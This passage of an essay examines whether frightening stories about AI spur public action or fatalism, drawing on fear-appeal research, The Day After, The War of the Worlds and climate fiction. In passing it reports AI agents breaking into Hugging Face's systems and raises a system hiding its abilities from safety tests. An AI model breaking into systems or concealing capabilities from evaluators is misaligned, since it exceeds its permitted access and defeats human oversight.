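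An experiment could test whether events raise concern on their own or whether stories shape how people interpret them. Researchers would randomly assign half the participants to read a story about an AI that escapes and half to read a story about something else. Half of each group would then read a report of the Hugging Face breach, and the other half an unrelated news report. If events raise concern on their own, the breach report should have about the same effect in both groups. If stories shape how people interpret events, the report should raise concern more among those who read the escape story, or make them more likely to blame the machine than the company.

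Such an experiment could easily miss the effect, because nearly everyone in the comparison group would already know a story about machines escaping, such as *The Terminator*. Researchers could avoid this by using a less familiar plot, such as one in which people gradually lose influence because companies and governments no longer need them. They could then test whether people who read the story interpret a report about lay-offs differently from the comparison group.

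Pollsters could also study real incidents by surveying the same people before and after them. The first survey would record which films and scenarios each person knows and how worried they are. If stories shape how people interpret incidents, then among people who were equally worried at first, those who know more stories should end up more worried. This difference should be larger after an AI escape than after an equally harmful event that resembles no well-known story, such as a faulty program wrongly cutting off people's benefits.

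## How fear can lead to action or to withdrawal

Worry about AI, whether it comes from a story or from the news, could lead people to do something about the danger or to turn away from it. Brin expects frightening stories to make people act, and Lepore expects them to make people submit. Deciding between them requires knowing what counts as giving up, because a person who turns away may be a fatalist or may only be anxious or in denial.

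### What makes someone a fatalist

Fatalism is the belief that nothing people do, alone or together, will change the outcome, whereas pessimism is the belief that the outcome will probably be bad. To tell them apart, one has to ask for the probability of disaster if people do nothing and the probability if they act, for example by agreeing a treaty on superintelligence.

| Chance of disaster without action | Chance with action | What the person is |
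|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | A pessimist with reason to act |
| 70% | 70% | A pessimist and a fatalist |
| 20% | 20% | A fatalist but not a pessimist |
| 20% | 5% | Neither |

Someone who puts the chance of disaster at 70% without action and 50% with it is pessimistic, but has a strong reason to act because they think action would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. A person who answers 20% to both questions is much more optimistic but has no reason to act. Strictly, a fatalist must give equal numbers for every action people could take, since a person who thinks treaties are useless may still trust technical research. The test also works only for people who see some danger, because those who see none will answer 0% twice without believing that people are powerless.

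A survey that collects only a risk estimate from each person cannot detect fatalism. The people who put existential risk at 70% after Soares's event at Harvard may have given up, or they may have started campaigning for a ban. Soares and Yudkowsky are deeply pessimistic, but they are far from fatalistic because they think a ban would prevent disaster.

Other people think a treaty would work but governments are very unlikely to sign one. If a woman puts the risk at 70% without a treaty and 50% with one, but gives the treaty only a 5% chance of being signed, her overall estimate is 69%. She may behave like a fatalist, though she isn't one. She already agrees that treaties work, so explaining why would be a waste of time. She needs evidence that governments sometimes sign them.

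Anxiety is an unpleasant feeling about what might happen, and people can feel it strongly while believing that action would help. Denial means refusing to accept a danger because accepting it would be painful. A person in denial may answer 0% to both of a pollster's questions, as a calm sceptic would, but for different reasons. Avoidance is behaviour, such as switching off the news or changing the subject. Someone who avoids the topic might still answer 70% and 50% if pressed.

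Technological determinism is the theory that technology follows its own path and changes society regardless of what people choose. It can lead to fatalism, but it doesn't have to. A determinist may think nobody can stop companies from building superintelligence and still think its safety depends on research.

### When doubt is correct

People can believe that collective action would make a disaster less likely but doubt that their own actions would matter. A nurse may believe that a treaty would reduce the chance of disaster from 70% to 50%, but that writing to her senator would change nothing.

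Her letter will almost certainly make no difference, but she may still be wrong to call it pointless. Suppose a million people, contributing equally, could bring the treaty about by campaigning. Each person's share of the 20-point reduction in risk would be 0.00002 percentage points. If the disaster would kill eight billion people, that share equals 1,600 lives saved on average. This assumes the campaign has a real effect, and her share is zero if the treaty would not reduce the danger.

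People can also be right to think that no collective effort would help. Nobody in 1700 could have deflected an asteroid, however many people had tried, but by 2022 NASA could change the path of a small one by crashing a spacecraft into it. With AI, nobody knows how much a treaty or more safety research would reduce the danger. A fatalist who puts the risk at 70% with or without such efforts needs evidence, and so does a campaigner who says they would lower it from 70% to 50%.

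### Witte's model of fear

Psychologists have tested frightening messages, called fear appeals, since the 1950s. *Appeal to fear in health care* recounts that Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach described three defensive reactions in 1953: people stopped paying attention, became hostile toward whoever delivered the message, or avoided the subject by forgetting it or playing it down. In 1970, Howard Leventhal separated people's efforts to control a danger from their efforts to control their fear of it, but he could not say what leads people to do one rather than the other.

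Kim Witte's extended parallel process model, from 1992, is an attempt to say what does. Allen and Witte (2004), in *Une méta-analyse des appels à la peur*, a shortened French translation of an earlier paper of theirs, set it out roughly like this:

1. People first weigh the threat, by asking how serious it is and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or remote, they ignore the message.
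2. If the threat seems serious and likely, they become afraid, and the fear drives them to weigh their efficacy. They ask whether the recommended action would work (response efficacy) and whether they could carry it out (self-efficacy).
3. If both answers are yes, they control the danger, usually by doing what the message recommends.
4. If either answer is no, they control the fear instead. They may deny the threat ("it won't happen to me"), avoid thinking about it, or decide that someone is trying to manipulate them and ignore the message for that reason.

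When a message contains no information about efficacy, people fall back on their experience and earlier beliefs.

In this model, a fatalist who hears a frightening warning already thinks no action would work, so she is likely to control her fear. Fatalism is therefore a cause of withdrawal. It might also be a result, because believing that nothing they do will matter can comfort people who would otherwise feel obliged to act. But the reactions Witte lists are denial, avoidance and resistance, and finding more of these in an experiment would not show that fear makes people fatalists.

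### One warning with two endings

Two versions of a leaflet about AI could both explain that companies may soon build systems they cannot control, and that these could kill everyone, including the reader's children. One version ends there. The other adds that the state senate will vote next month on a bill requiring independent safety tests, explains how such tests could catch a dangerous system before its release, and gives a phone number and a two-sentence script.

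Both versions describe the same threat, but if Witte is right, readers who take it seriously should respond differently depending on which one they read. Those with the shorter leaflet have to work out for themselves whether anything would help. A woman who once helped to save a local hospital may think of something, while a man who has never seen a politician change course will probably throw the leaflet away and try to forget it. More readers of the longer leaflet should make the call, because seeing how to do it gives them self-efficacy and the explanation of the tests gives them response efficacy.

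The extra paragraph could still fail. A phone call may seem absurdly small next to human extinction, and the reader has to believe that calls influence senators, that the bill will pass, that companies will obey it, and that the tests will catch a system that is trying to hide its abilities. If she doubts any of these, then on Witte's account she will respond as she would to the shorter leaflet.

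The warnings that went viral differ in the same way. Anyone could follow Shumer's advice to practise using AI, but doing so would help a reader who feared for both her job and her life to protect only her job. Yudkowsky and Soares proposed a ban that would work if they are right, but no reader can enact it.

### What the meta-analyses found

Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, mostly measure the effects of fear appeals by *d*, the difference between two groups' averages in standard deviations. The largest, *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015), covered 248 samples with 27,372 people and found a *d* of 0.29. The average person who saw the more frightening message therefore moved further towards its recommendation than about 61% of the comparison group.

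Witte and Allen (2000), in *A meta-analysis of fear appeals*, had found much the same. The strength of a fear appeal correlated with people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour at 0.11 to 0.15, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.22 to 0.30. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used much stricter criteria, accepting only experiments that varied both threat and efficacy and measured what people did, and only six qualified. Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, combined 158 comparisons to find out which kind of efficacy matters.

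| Meta-analysis | Effect of fear with efficacy (*d*) | Effect of fear without efficacy (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Peters and colleagues | 0.31 | No effect found |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 0.35 | 0.18 |

The bottom row compares messages that explained that the recommended action works with messages that did not mention whether it does.

The researchers agree that fear works better with efficacy, but disagree about its effect alone. Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear alone has about half the effect, while Peters and colleagues found no effect. Peters and colleagues advise campaigners to use threats only when a pilot study has shown that the campaign raises efficacy. Their method suits the question better because the experimenters varied efficacy themselves. Most of Tannenbaum and colleagues' comparisons are between different studies, whose messages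 may also have differed in other ways. But Peters and colleagues had only six experiments, which could easily have missed a small effect.

Neither result shows that fear without efficacy backfires on average. Allen and Witte's own data give little support to their warning to health campaigners about a "boomerang effect". When messages offered little efficacy, a strong threat persuaded people more than a weak one, which Allen and Witte had not expected. Bigsby and Albarracín found 17 comparisons in which the frightening message cast doubt on the recommended action, and the average effect was still positive, at 0.23. They suspect, though, that researchers sometimes write the frightening message more persuasively than the comparison message.

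Results from single experiments vary far more than these averages. In one experiment, a frightening message urging people with bulimia to seek help had an effect of 1.40 when it described getting help as easy, and −0.60 when it described getting help as hard. In another, about exercise, a threat had an effect of 1.42 without efficacy information, slightly more than with it. Each figure comes from between 22 and 40 people, so someone who cites just one of these studies could support very different conclusions depending on which one they choose.

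A message can also increase action and withdrawal at the same time. Suppose that after a mild film about AI, 10 people in 100 write to a politician and 10 refuse to think about the subject again, while after a frightening one, 20 write and 25 refuse. The frightening film leads 10 more people to write, but 15 more to refuse. Allen and Witte found that stronger fear appeals had a correlation of 0.20 with defensive reactions, higher than their correlation with attitudes, intentions or behaviour. An average that measures only how far people followed the advice can therefore leave out people who stopped listening.

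More fear does not seem to make a message more persuasive beyond a certain point. Tannenbaum and colleagues compared high with moderate fear in 21 samples and found a difference of −0.05, which could easily be zero. If the same holds for AI, a story in which everyone dies may persuade people no better than one in which an AI system shuts down a city's hospitals.

Some psychologists doubt that fear appeals work. *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence* (Kok, Peters and three colleagues, 2018) reviewed the evidence and concluded that it does not support positive effects. White and Albarracín replied in *Investigating Belief Falsehood* (2018) that fear appeals do change behaviour in laboratory experiments. They could both be right about different settings, because participants in a laboratory have to look at the message, while people at home can change the channel. Intentions are also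 easier to change than behaviour. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* reviewed 54 articles and found that fear generally improved attitudes and intentions. Only one of the articles measured behaviour, and in that study, adding fear to a flipchart about tetanus made no difference to how many people got vaccinated.

### Reminders of death

Terror management theory, developed by the psychologists Jeff Greenberg, Tom Pyszczynski and Sheldon Solomon, explains withdrawal differently. It starts from the idea that people know they will die and would be terrified if they thought about it much. When something reminds them of death, they first push the thought away, for instance by finding fault with the message. Later, when no longer thinking about death directly, they protect themselves by strengthening their self-esteem and pursuing long-term goals.

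A warning about extinction is a reminder of death, so terror management theory predicts that people will immediately look for reasons to dismiss it. The Budapest students who placed a robot takeover in the distant future might have been doing this. The theory also predicts that people will later hold on more tightly to whatever makes them feel worthwhile. An activist might campaign harder, while an engineer who is proud of building AI might become more devoted to the work. Witte would expect the engineer to respond if somebody showed him an effective step he could take, but terror management theory predicts that he would resist that step if it meant giving up the work he is proud of.

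People reminded of their own death may comfort themselves with the thought that their children, country or work will outlive them, but extinction would destroy all of these. The prospect of extinction might make people more attached to these things or might take away the comfort they give, and the theory does not clearly predict which.

Tannenbaum and colleagues tested some of these predictions on health messages. In theory, mentioning death should weaken a message that asks people to give up something that boosts their self-esteem, such as tanning. The average effect of such messages was −0.11 when they mentioned death and 0.48 when they did not. Messages that mention death should also work better after a delay. Their average effect was 0.16 on the same day and 0.35 after more than two weeks. Both differences were in the predicted direction, but the margins of error overlapped, so the researchers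 counted the predictions as unsupported. Because the 0.48 came from only six samples, this lack of support is only weak evidence against the theory.

The wider evidence for terror management theory is mixed. Burke, Martens and Faucher (2010) combined 277 experiments and found a fairly large average correlation of 0.35, but journals are more likely to publish experiments that succeed. In a well-known 1994 experiment, American students who had written about their own death showed a stronger preference for an author who praised the United States over one who criticised it. Klein and colleagues (2022) repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with about 1,550 people, as part of *Many Labs 4*, and found no effect. Defenders of the theory objected that the team had not followed its own plan for sample sizes. Until that dispute is settled, the theory is a weak basis for predicting how people react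 to stories about extinction.

### From vaccines to treaties

About 80% of the messages that Bigsby and Albarracín analysed were about health. Someone who fears tetanus can protect herself by getting vaccinated, whatever her neighbours do, but she cannot protect herself from superintelligence, because only governments and companies can reduce that danger. Getting vaccinated is both the solution and something she can do herself, whereas a warning about AI has to persuade her separately that some policy would work and that her own action would make that policy more likely.

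Messages about the environment are closer to warnings about AI than health messages are, and their effects look weak. Bigsby and Albarracín found an average effect of 0.06 on intentions and behaviour across 11 comparisons, against 0.55 for messages about cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, found an average of 0.24 for environmental and social topics, with a margin of error from almost nothing to 0.45. These messages may have differed from the health messages in ways other than topic, but the figures are a reason to expect warnings about AI to have less effect than the overall averages suggest.

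Bigsby and Albarracín also found that response efficacy made fear appeals more effective, while self-efficacy had no detectable additional effect. If this holds for AI, campaigners should focus more on explaining why a safety test or a treaty would work, and less on reassuring people that phone calls are easy. But the claim that such measures would work is harder to make honestly, because AI researchers disagree about whether any proposed law would prevent a catastrophe, whereas doctors know how well a tetanus vaccine works. The finding also may not carry over to AI, because only one of the 84 papers varied self-efficacy separately, and people usually doubt their ability to influence Congress more than their ability to get an injection.

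Tannenbaum and colleagues found that fear appeals had about twice the effect when they recommended something people do once (0.43) as when they recommended something people have to keep doing (0.21). A frightening film might therefore persuade people to sign a petition more easily than to stay active in a movement for years.

Witte's model also leaves out the temptation to let other people do the campaigning. This hardly arises with vaccines, because nobody can have an injection on someone else's behalf. Someone who is convinced that a treaty would work, and that he could help bring it about, may still stay at home because he expects enough others to turn up. His inaction doesn't come from low efficacy, denial or fatalism.

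This might help explain why the pessimistic statement that Battiston and colleagues tested did not make people more willing to sign a petition. The invented politician had promised to protect workers, so some readers may have thought somebody was already dealing with the problem.

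## What earlier disaster stories did to their audiences

Most research on fear appeals uses short messages about health, but some disaster stories have reached national audiences. People who write about AI warnings cite two of them as precedents, a radio play about Martians and a television film about nuclear war. Stories about climate change are a third comparison, and better experiments have tested their effects.

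### The Martian panic of 1938

On 30 October 1938, Orson Welles broadcast a radio version of H. G. Wells's novel *The War of the Worlds*, presenting the Martian invasion as breaking news. Krugman compared the Citrini memo to this broadcast, since both describe invented events as if they had happened. He repeated the familiar account that thousands of Americans panicked, packed into churches, fled their homes and jammed switchboards.

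Historians dispute most of this. A telephone survey of 5,000 households that evening found that only about 2% had tuned in, and most of those knew the play was fiction, according to the Library of Congress (2016). Snopes' *War of the Worlds* adds that many more people were probably listening to a popular ventriloquist on another station.

The usual evidence for a panic comes from the psychologist Hadley Cantril's 1940 book *The Invasion from Mars*, which *Checking Up on The Invasion from Mars* (Pooley and Socolow, 2013) calls a "misremembered classic". Cantril estimated that about six million people heard the broadcast and that at least 1.2 million of them were "frightened", "disturbed" or "excited". As Big Think's *Halloween's Media Myth* points out, he did not define these words, and none of them means panicked. Even on his figures, about four in five listeners had none of these reactions.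 His estimate of the audience is also more than twice what the telephone survey implies. He relied on interviews conducted weeks later, when some people may have thought they had heard the broadcast because they had read so much about it.

The *War of the Worlds* radio broadcast terrified some listeners. The Daily Beast's *The 'War of the Worlds' Panic Is a Myth* (2015) describes a Manhattan couple who spent their last six dollars on train tickets to escape the Martians. Telephone lines jammed in New York and a few other cities, but Socolow argues in *The Hyped Panic Over 'War of the Worlds'* that nearly all the alarm was brief. *Life* magazine staged the famous photograph of a farmer waiting for the aliens with a gun. Newspapers had a motive to exaggerate the panic because radio was a new competitor that they wanted to show was untrustworthy.

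The broadcast would be a poor guide to AI stories even if the panic had been real. The frightened listeners thought the Martians had already landed, whereas people who read Citrini's memo in February 2026 knew that it was set in the future, in June 2028. Krugman also suggests that the Depression and the approach of war had left Americans ready to panic, and that political turmoil later did the same to investors. He may be right about investors, but if few people panicked in 1938, there was little panic for the Depression and the approach of war to explain.

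### A hundred million viewers

*The Day After* had a far larger audience. *Remember! It's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) reports that about 100 million Americans watched the film when ABC showed it on 20 November 1983. It follows farmers, doctors and students around Kansas City and Lawrence, Kansas, through a nuclear attack and the weeks of radiation sickness afterwards. The historian David Craig explains in GBH's *Forty Years After The Day After* (2023) that the Defense Department offered to help with the production if the script blamed the Soviet Union for the war, but the film-makers refused.

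Activists and officials both expected the film to change minds. The nuclear freeze movement wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Its members organised viewing parties and discussion groups, and one activist boasted that ABC was "doing a $7 million advertising job for our issue". The White House was worried enough to write talking points for officials and friendly columnists. Psychiatrists warned people not to watch alone. Doctors in an anti-nuclear group kept the next day free for distressed viewers, but the hotlines for those viewers received few calls.

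Researchers had rarely had such a good opportunity to study a film. Fiske (1986), in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, reviewed the resulting studies:

| What researchers measured | Change after the broadcast |
|---|---|
| How much people thought about nuclear war | Rose, then faded after several weeks |
| Expectations of survival, shelter, food and medical care | Became gloomier |
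| Worry and hopelessness | Rose in some studies but not in others |
| Views on arms control and defence spending | No measurable change |
| Requests for information from anti-nuclear groups | Rose |

More than a dozen of the studies found no effect on policy views, whether researchers questioned people minutes or months later. Crossen, Smith and colleagues (1986), in *Before and After The Day After*, surveyed random samples of Americans by telephone on the evening of the broadcast, some before the film and some after. Attitudes to nuclear weapons hardly changed. Unexpectedly, public support for President Reagan rose, although the film's director had hoped to discredit his policies.

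One reason for the lack of change is that 77% of Americans already supported a freeze if both countries took part, so there were few people left to convert. The film also showed what a nuclear war would be like without showing how to prevent one. Supporters of a large arsenal could agree that such a war would be horrible and still conclude that America needed its missiles to deter it.

A series with the opposite politics also barely shifted opinion on military spending. In 1987, ABC showed *Amerika*, about life under Soviet occupation. Beforehand, 45% of people thought America spent too much on its armed forces and 15% thought it spent too little. Among those who watched, the figures were 42% and 15%, according to the Ethics and Public Policy Center (1987).

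### More willing to act, but less hopeful

Researchers disagree about whether *The Day After* made people feel powerless. Fiske concluded that it had essentially no effect on their sense of efficacy. But in *Fallout From The Day After*, Schofield and Pavelchak (1989) surveyed people at home two weeks before the broadcast and again afterwards, and found that they had become less confident in their own power to help prevent a nuclear war. People also thought they were less likely to survive one, and were less keen to survive it. Yet they were more likely to say they would take part in anti-nuclear activities, especially if they had watched the film.

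Witte's model of fear instead predicts that people who are frightened and feel powerless will avoid the subject or deny the danger. Perhaps viewers' sense that they could make a difference fell only a little, so they still thought it worth trying. Or they may have told an interviewer they would act and then done nothing. ABC received about 1,000 telephone calls, roughly one for every 100,000 viewers, and the people who contacted anti-nuclear groups mostly wanted information.

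It is also unclear how much of the change the film caused. Many of the effects appeared among people who had not watched it, so Schofield and Pavelchak think the publicity contributed. News from the week of the broadcast could also have made people gloomier about nuclear war and more inclined to protest. West Germany's parliament approved the deployment of new American missiles, and Soviet negotiators walked out of arms talks in Geneva.

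*Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, a dissertation from the University of Connecticut, found no effect of watching *The Day After*. People who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it, so simply comparing viewers with non-viewers could make the film seem more empowering than it was. In a separate experiment, a frightening message made women more active on nuclear weapons and men less active, so the average effect of fear could be small even if it strongly affected both groups.

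Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, describes Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman's analysis of surveys of American high school seniors from 1975 to 1984. They found that worry about nuclear war was almost unrelated to despair, the belief that humanity would probably be destroyed. Students who often worried were more interested in politics and more willing to take part in it, while those who despaired were less interested and less willing.

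The despairing students were pessimists in the sense used earlier, since the survey measured how likely they thought destruction was, not whether they thought anyone could prevent it. Pessimism need not lead to withdrawal, but these students were both pessimistic and withdrawn. The surveys cannot show which came first. Many of the despairing students felt worthless and cut off from other people, and a teenager who already felt that way might expect the worst of everything.

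After the film, ABC broadcast a discussion in which the presenter, Ted Koppel, asked Secretary of State George Shultz whether there was anything American citizens could do. Shultz replied that they could support the president's policies. When Koppel asked what else, Shultz did not answer. Three weeks earlier, the astronomer Carl Sagan had written a magazine article warning that smoke and dust from a nuclear war could freeze the planet. The article included a box, headed "Something you can do", with advice to write to the American and Soviet leaders. Powell points out that a letter seems a very small response to the end of the world.

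### One viewer with the power to act

Ronald Reagan saw the film before the public did and later wrote that it had left him "greatly depressed". *The Day After* (Craig, 2023) argues that the events of that autumn, including his viewing of the film, led to "a stark reversal" in his rhetoric and policy.

Overpeck sees no immediate change in policy. Reagan sped up research on a defence against nuclear missiles and still insisted on putting new American missiles in Europe, because he thought they would bring the Soviets back to negotiations. Two days after the broadcast, he told the public that the film "didn't say anything we didn't already know", though a president defending his policies would probably say that whatever he felt.

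The film was also one of several alarming events that autumn. In September, a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing everyone on board. In early November, the Soviet military nearly mistook a NATO exercise for the start of a nuclear attack. If Reagan became more afraid of war, either event could explain it. The film clearly upset him, but the evidence that it changed his policy is weak.

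Still, a frightened president can do more about nuclear weapons than millions of other viewers can, and the surveys would not detect that effect. Surveys could also miss the influence of *AI 2027*, whose readers include the vice-president, J. D. Vance.

### Did viewers need Hiroshima?

Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of human extinction do little to mobilise the public against the dangers of AI. A 1983 film about nuclear war is an apparent counterexample, but they argue that it succeeded because viewers could relate it to something real. Viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and millions of people remembered cities burning in the Second World War. Nobody has seen a superintelligence take over, so a film about one would lack this advantage.

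The first problem with this argument is that the film succeeded much less than they suppose. It drew attention to nuclear war for a few weeks but did not change what people wanted their government to do, so there is no large success to attribute to memories of Hiroshima.

Few of the film's American viewers had memories of wartime bombing. No city on the American mainland had suffered such bombing, and most Americans alive in 1983 were born after 1945. Photographs of Hiroshima had not given them a very concrete idea of nuclear war. When interviewers asked for a description of one, people mostly spoke in general terms about ruined buildings and total destruction, whereas survivors of Hiroshima talked almost entirely about human suffering.

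A precedent also does not guarantee that people will care. Hiroshima was more recent in the 1960s and 1970s than in the early 1980s, but the historian Paul Boyer called his study of American attitudes between 1963 and 1980 *From Activism to Apathy*. Something other than the memory of Hiroshima must have revived protest by the early 1980s, and the new missiles and Reagan's hostile speeches are obvious candidates.

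Trippenbach and colleagues could still be right that a precedent is necessary, even if it is not sufficient. To show that, they would need examples of stories about unfamiliar dangers that failed where similar stories about familiar dangers succeeded. Unfamiliarity may even help a story inform people. Young and politically inexperienced viewers said they learned the most from *The Day After*. A film about AI might therefore change beliefs more than a film about nuclear war did, because its audience would know less to begin with.

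### A sudden ice age

*The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) depicts a danger with no precedent in living memory. Global warming shuts down an ocean current in the North Atlantic, and within days storms and a new ice age overwhelm the northern hemisphere. Scientists do worry about the current, but not about a change this fast.

In *Before and After The Day After Tomorrow* (2004), Anthony Leiserowitz studied the film's effect on the American public. He originally planned to run national surveys before, during and after its release, according to a grant record on Grantome. He expected the film to make people think of climate change as abrupt and catastrophic instead of gradual. In the survey after the release, he compared 139 people who had seen the film with 390 who had not. Of the viewers, 83% were somewhat or very concerned about global warming, compared with 72% of the others. Viewers also thought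 disasters such as flooded cities were more likely, and were more willing to act on climate change.

People who were already worried may have been more likely to see the film, so part of the 11-point gap probably existed beforehand. Even if the film caused the whole gap, it would have raised national concern by only about one percentage point, because about one adult in ten saw it in the cinema. Consistent with such a small effect, Leiserowitz found no shift in public opinion as a whole.

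Cinema-goers in Germany reacted differently. They came out thinking climate change was less likely, perhaps because they now associated it with an implausible ice age, but they were also more willing to act or to ask politicians to act.

### Stories that wear off

Experiments on climate fiction avoid the problem that people choose which films to see. In *Environmental Literature as Persuasion* (2020), Schneider-Mayerson, Gustafson, Leiserowitz and colleagues randomly assigned Americans to read a short story about climate change or one on another subject. One of the climate stories, Paolo Bacigalupi's "The Tamarisk Hunter", is set in an American Southwest where water is so scarce that a man earns his living by pulling up trees that use a lot of it.

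People who read a climate story became slightly more concerned about global warming than people who read the other story, but the difference was no longer statistically significant a month later. The attention that *The Day After* attracted also faded, as did the effect of the invented politician's warning about AI. But one story of a few thousand words may be too little to have a lasting effect, and reading several such stories a year might keep renewing the concern.

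Outside experiments, climate fiction mostly reaches people who need little persuading. Schneider-Mayerson surveyed 161 American readers of climate fiction for *The Influence of Climate Fiction* (2018) and found that they were younger, more liberal and more concerned about climate change than non-readers. Many described feelings such as sadness and helplessness, which he feared could discourage them from acting.

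### More sharing, fewer trees

The largest test of whether gloom discourages action is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell, Bak-Coleman and colleagues, 2024), an experiment with 59,440 people in 63 countries. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of eleven short exercises or to a control group that read a passage from a novel. In the gloomy exercise, people read frightening facts about the consequences of climate change. Another exercise was writing a letter to someone in a future generation.

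The researchers then measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, willingness to share a fact about food and carbon emissions on social media, and effort on a dull task. In the task, people searched pages of numbers for those that fitted a rule. The researchers paid for a tree to be planted for every page a person completed, up to eight pages.

The gloomy exercise increased willingness to share a fact by about 12%, more than any other exercise, but it reduced the number of trees participants earned by searching through numbers. Posting a fact takes a few seconds, while the search is tedious, so fear may encourage people to spread a warning without making them work to reduce the danger. If AI stories have the same effect, the millions of views of Shumer's essay would be weak evidence of how many people were ready to do anything difficult.

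But the result is not good evidence that gloom made people give up. Several other exercises also reduced tree planting, and none of the eleven increased it. People who read frightening facts and people who wrote a hopeful letter may both have been tired by the time they reached the task, which was to search for numbers on a screen. The task is also an odd measure of activism, since people who would join a march might refuse to do it.

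In *Optimistic vs. pessimistic endings in climate change appeals* (2020), Brandi Morris and colleagues found that climate messages with pessimistic endings raised people's sense of risk more than those with optimistic endings. In one of their three experiments, a pessimistic ending also strengthened the belief that action would make a difference.

### Does climate doom lead to inaction?

Many young people are extremely pessimistic about the climate. Caroline Hickman and colleagues (2021) surveyed 10,000 people aged 16 to 25 in ten countries, and 56% agreed that "humanity is doomed". Someone could agree without being fatalistic. She might agree because she thinks governments are doing too little, and be organising a protest for the same reason.

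People who are distressed about climate change tend to do more about it. Charles Ogunbode and colleagues (2022) analysed surveys of 12,246 people in 32 countries. In 24 of the countries, people who were more anxious about climate change did more for the environment in their daily lives, and in 12 they were more involved in environmental activism. Anxiety was linked more consistently to worse mental wellbeing, in 31 countries. In the United States, Matthew Ballew and colleagues (2024) also found that people distressed about climate change were more likely to take collective action or be willing to take it.

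Activists spend much of their time reading about climate disasters, which could make them anxious, so these surveys do not show that distress causes activism. Distress is also different from fatalism, so the surveys do not show that fatalism is harmless. Adam Mayer and Keith Smith (2019) examined fatalism directly, using surveys from across Europe. They found that people who thought climate change was unstoppable were less likely to change their behaviour or to be willing to pay to reduce it.

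The findings on climate therefore match Diamond and Bachman's on nuclear war. People who worry are usually more active than those who don't, while people who think the outcome is settled are less active. It remains unclear how often a frightening story convinces worried people that the outcome is settled.

### Which features AI shares

Audiences might respond differently to these stories depending on whether the danger has a precedent, whether the story gives people something to do, and whether a political movement already exists for them to join.

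| Story | Precedent | Something to do | Existing movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The War of the Worlds* | None | Nothing useful | None |
| *The Day After* | Two destroyed cities | Nothing in the film, but activists gave out a phone number | A large one |
| *The Day After Tomorrow* | Gradual warming, but no sudden ice age | Very little | A large one |
| Dystopian narratives about AI | AI break-ins, but no catastrophe | Advice in some essays and books, little in most films | A young one |

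On the first feature, whether the disaster has a precedent, AI is closest to climate change in 2004. People have seen AI agents break into computers but have to imagine an AI catastrophe, just as people in 2004 had seen temperatures rise but had to imagine a climate catastrophe. *The Day After Tomorrow* still seems to have worried at least some of its audience, so AI stories can probably worry people without a full precedent.

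AI stories vary more than the older ones in whether they propose a clear policy. Yudkowsky and Soares demand a ban, which is as easy to understand as a nuclear freeze, while *The Matrix* offers no policy at all. Research on nuclear activism suggests that this matters. Fiske found that anti-nuclear activists held much the same opinions as other Americans, only somewhat more strongly. They differed mainly in thinking about nuclear war often and in believing that citizens could help prevent it. A film can make people think about a danger for a few weeks, but *The Day After* did nothing to convince viewers that they could help prevent it.

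A movement can use those few weeks. Viewers of *The Day After* could call a number, and an anti-nuclear group would send them advice on writing to Congress and joining a local branch. Listeners to *The War of the Worlds* could call only the police. These cases are too few to show how much difference a movement makes, since the stories also differed in their medium, their audience and the politics of the time.

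The nuclear freeze movement was already declining when *The Day After* appeared. About a million people had marched in New York in June 1982, but the Senate had recently rejected a freeze, and the share of Americans who thought nuclear war was likely had passed its peak. The film did not reverse the decline. The movement against dangerous AI is at an earlier stage, so a popular film could bring in people who have never heard of it. But fewer local groups would be ready to receive them, and many viewers would probably lose interest before anyone asked them to do anything.

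## Evidence of mobilisation and of fatalism about AI

Someone can want AI slowed down and also feel that nothing they do will slow it. Surveys may therefore find signs of both mobilisation and fatalism in the same audience, and high levels of one do not imply low levels of the other. The case for dystopian narratives depends on the stories producing more action without also producing more resignation.

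### Eighteen messages about AI

In October 2025, Trippenbach and colleagues tested which warnings about AI would make Americans most likely to do something, such as sign a petition or contact a representative. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

The study used maximum difference scaling. Each of the 1,063 participants saw four randomly chosen messages, picked the most and the least compelling, and did this 15 times with different sets. A message scores well if people often pick it as the most compelling and seldom as the least. Participants have to choose between messages, whereas people who rate messages one at a time tend to give them all high marks.

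Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People were more likely to reject the messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk, and existential risk came last. The paper's abstract calls it the weakest theme "across all demographics", but in the detailed results it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

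A ranking does not show how much any of the messages would achieve. If a message about jobs would get 12 people in 100 to sign a petition, existential risk could rank last whether its message would get 10 people to sign or none. The method would rank one message first even if none of them had any effect.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message was "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." People disliked it so much that it lowered the result for the whole theme. Without it, people picked the mental health messages as the best about as often as the worst. The messages on existential risk may also have been poor examples of their theme.

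Participants said what would move them, but they were not asked to sign anything. In the experiment by Battiston and colleagues, a politician's warning increased support for intervention but not willingness to sign a petition. Focus groups run by Trippenbach and colleagues suggest similar caution about jobs, their best theme. People cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain. A frightening message about jobs might therefore prompt people to take evening classes before it prompts them to write to a senator.

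The researchers work for the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank CFG, and they wanted to find out how to mobilise the public. They take extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they had already argued on theoretical grounds that such messages would fail, and they chose the wording. They also ran the test nine months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and a sentence about AI escaping human control may sound less abstract now.

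The test is better evidence about slogans than about stories. Some of the messages used storytelling, and plain statements of a risk worked better than these on the topics of jobs and children. But a one-sentence story has no characters to care about and no room to explain how a disaster happens.

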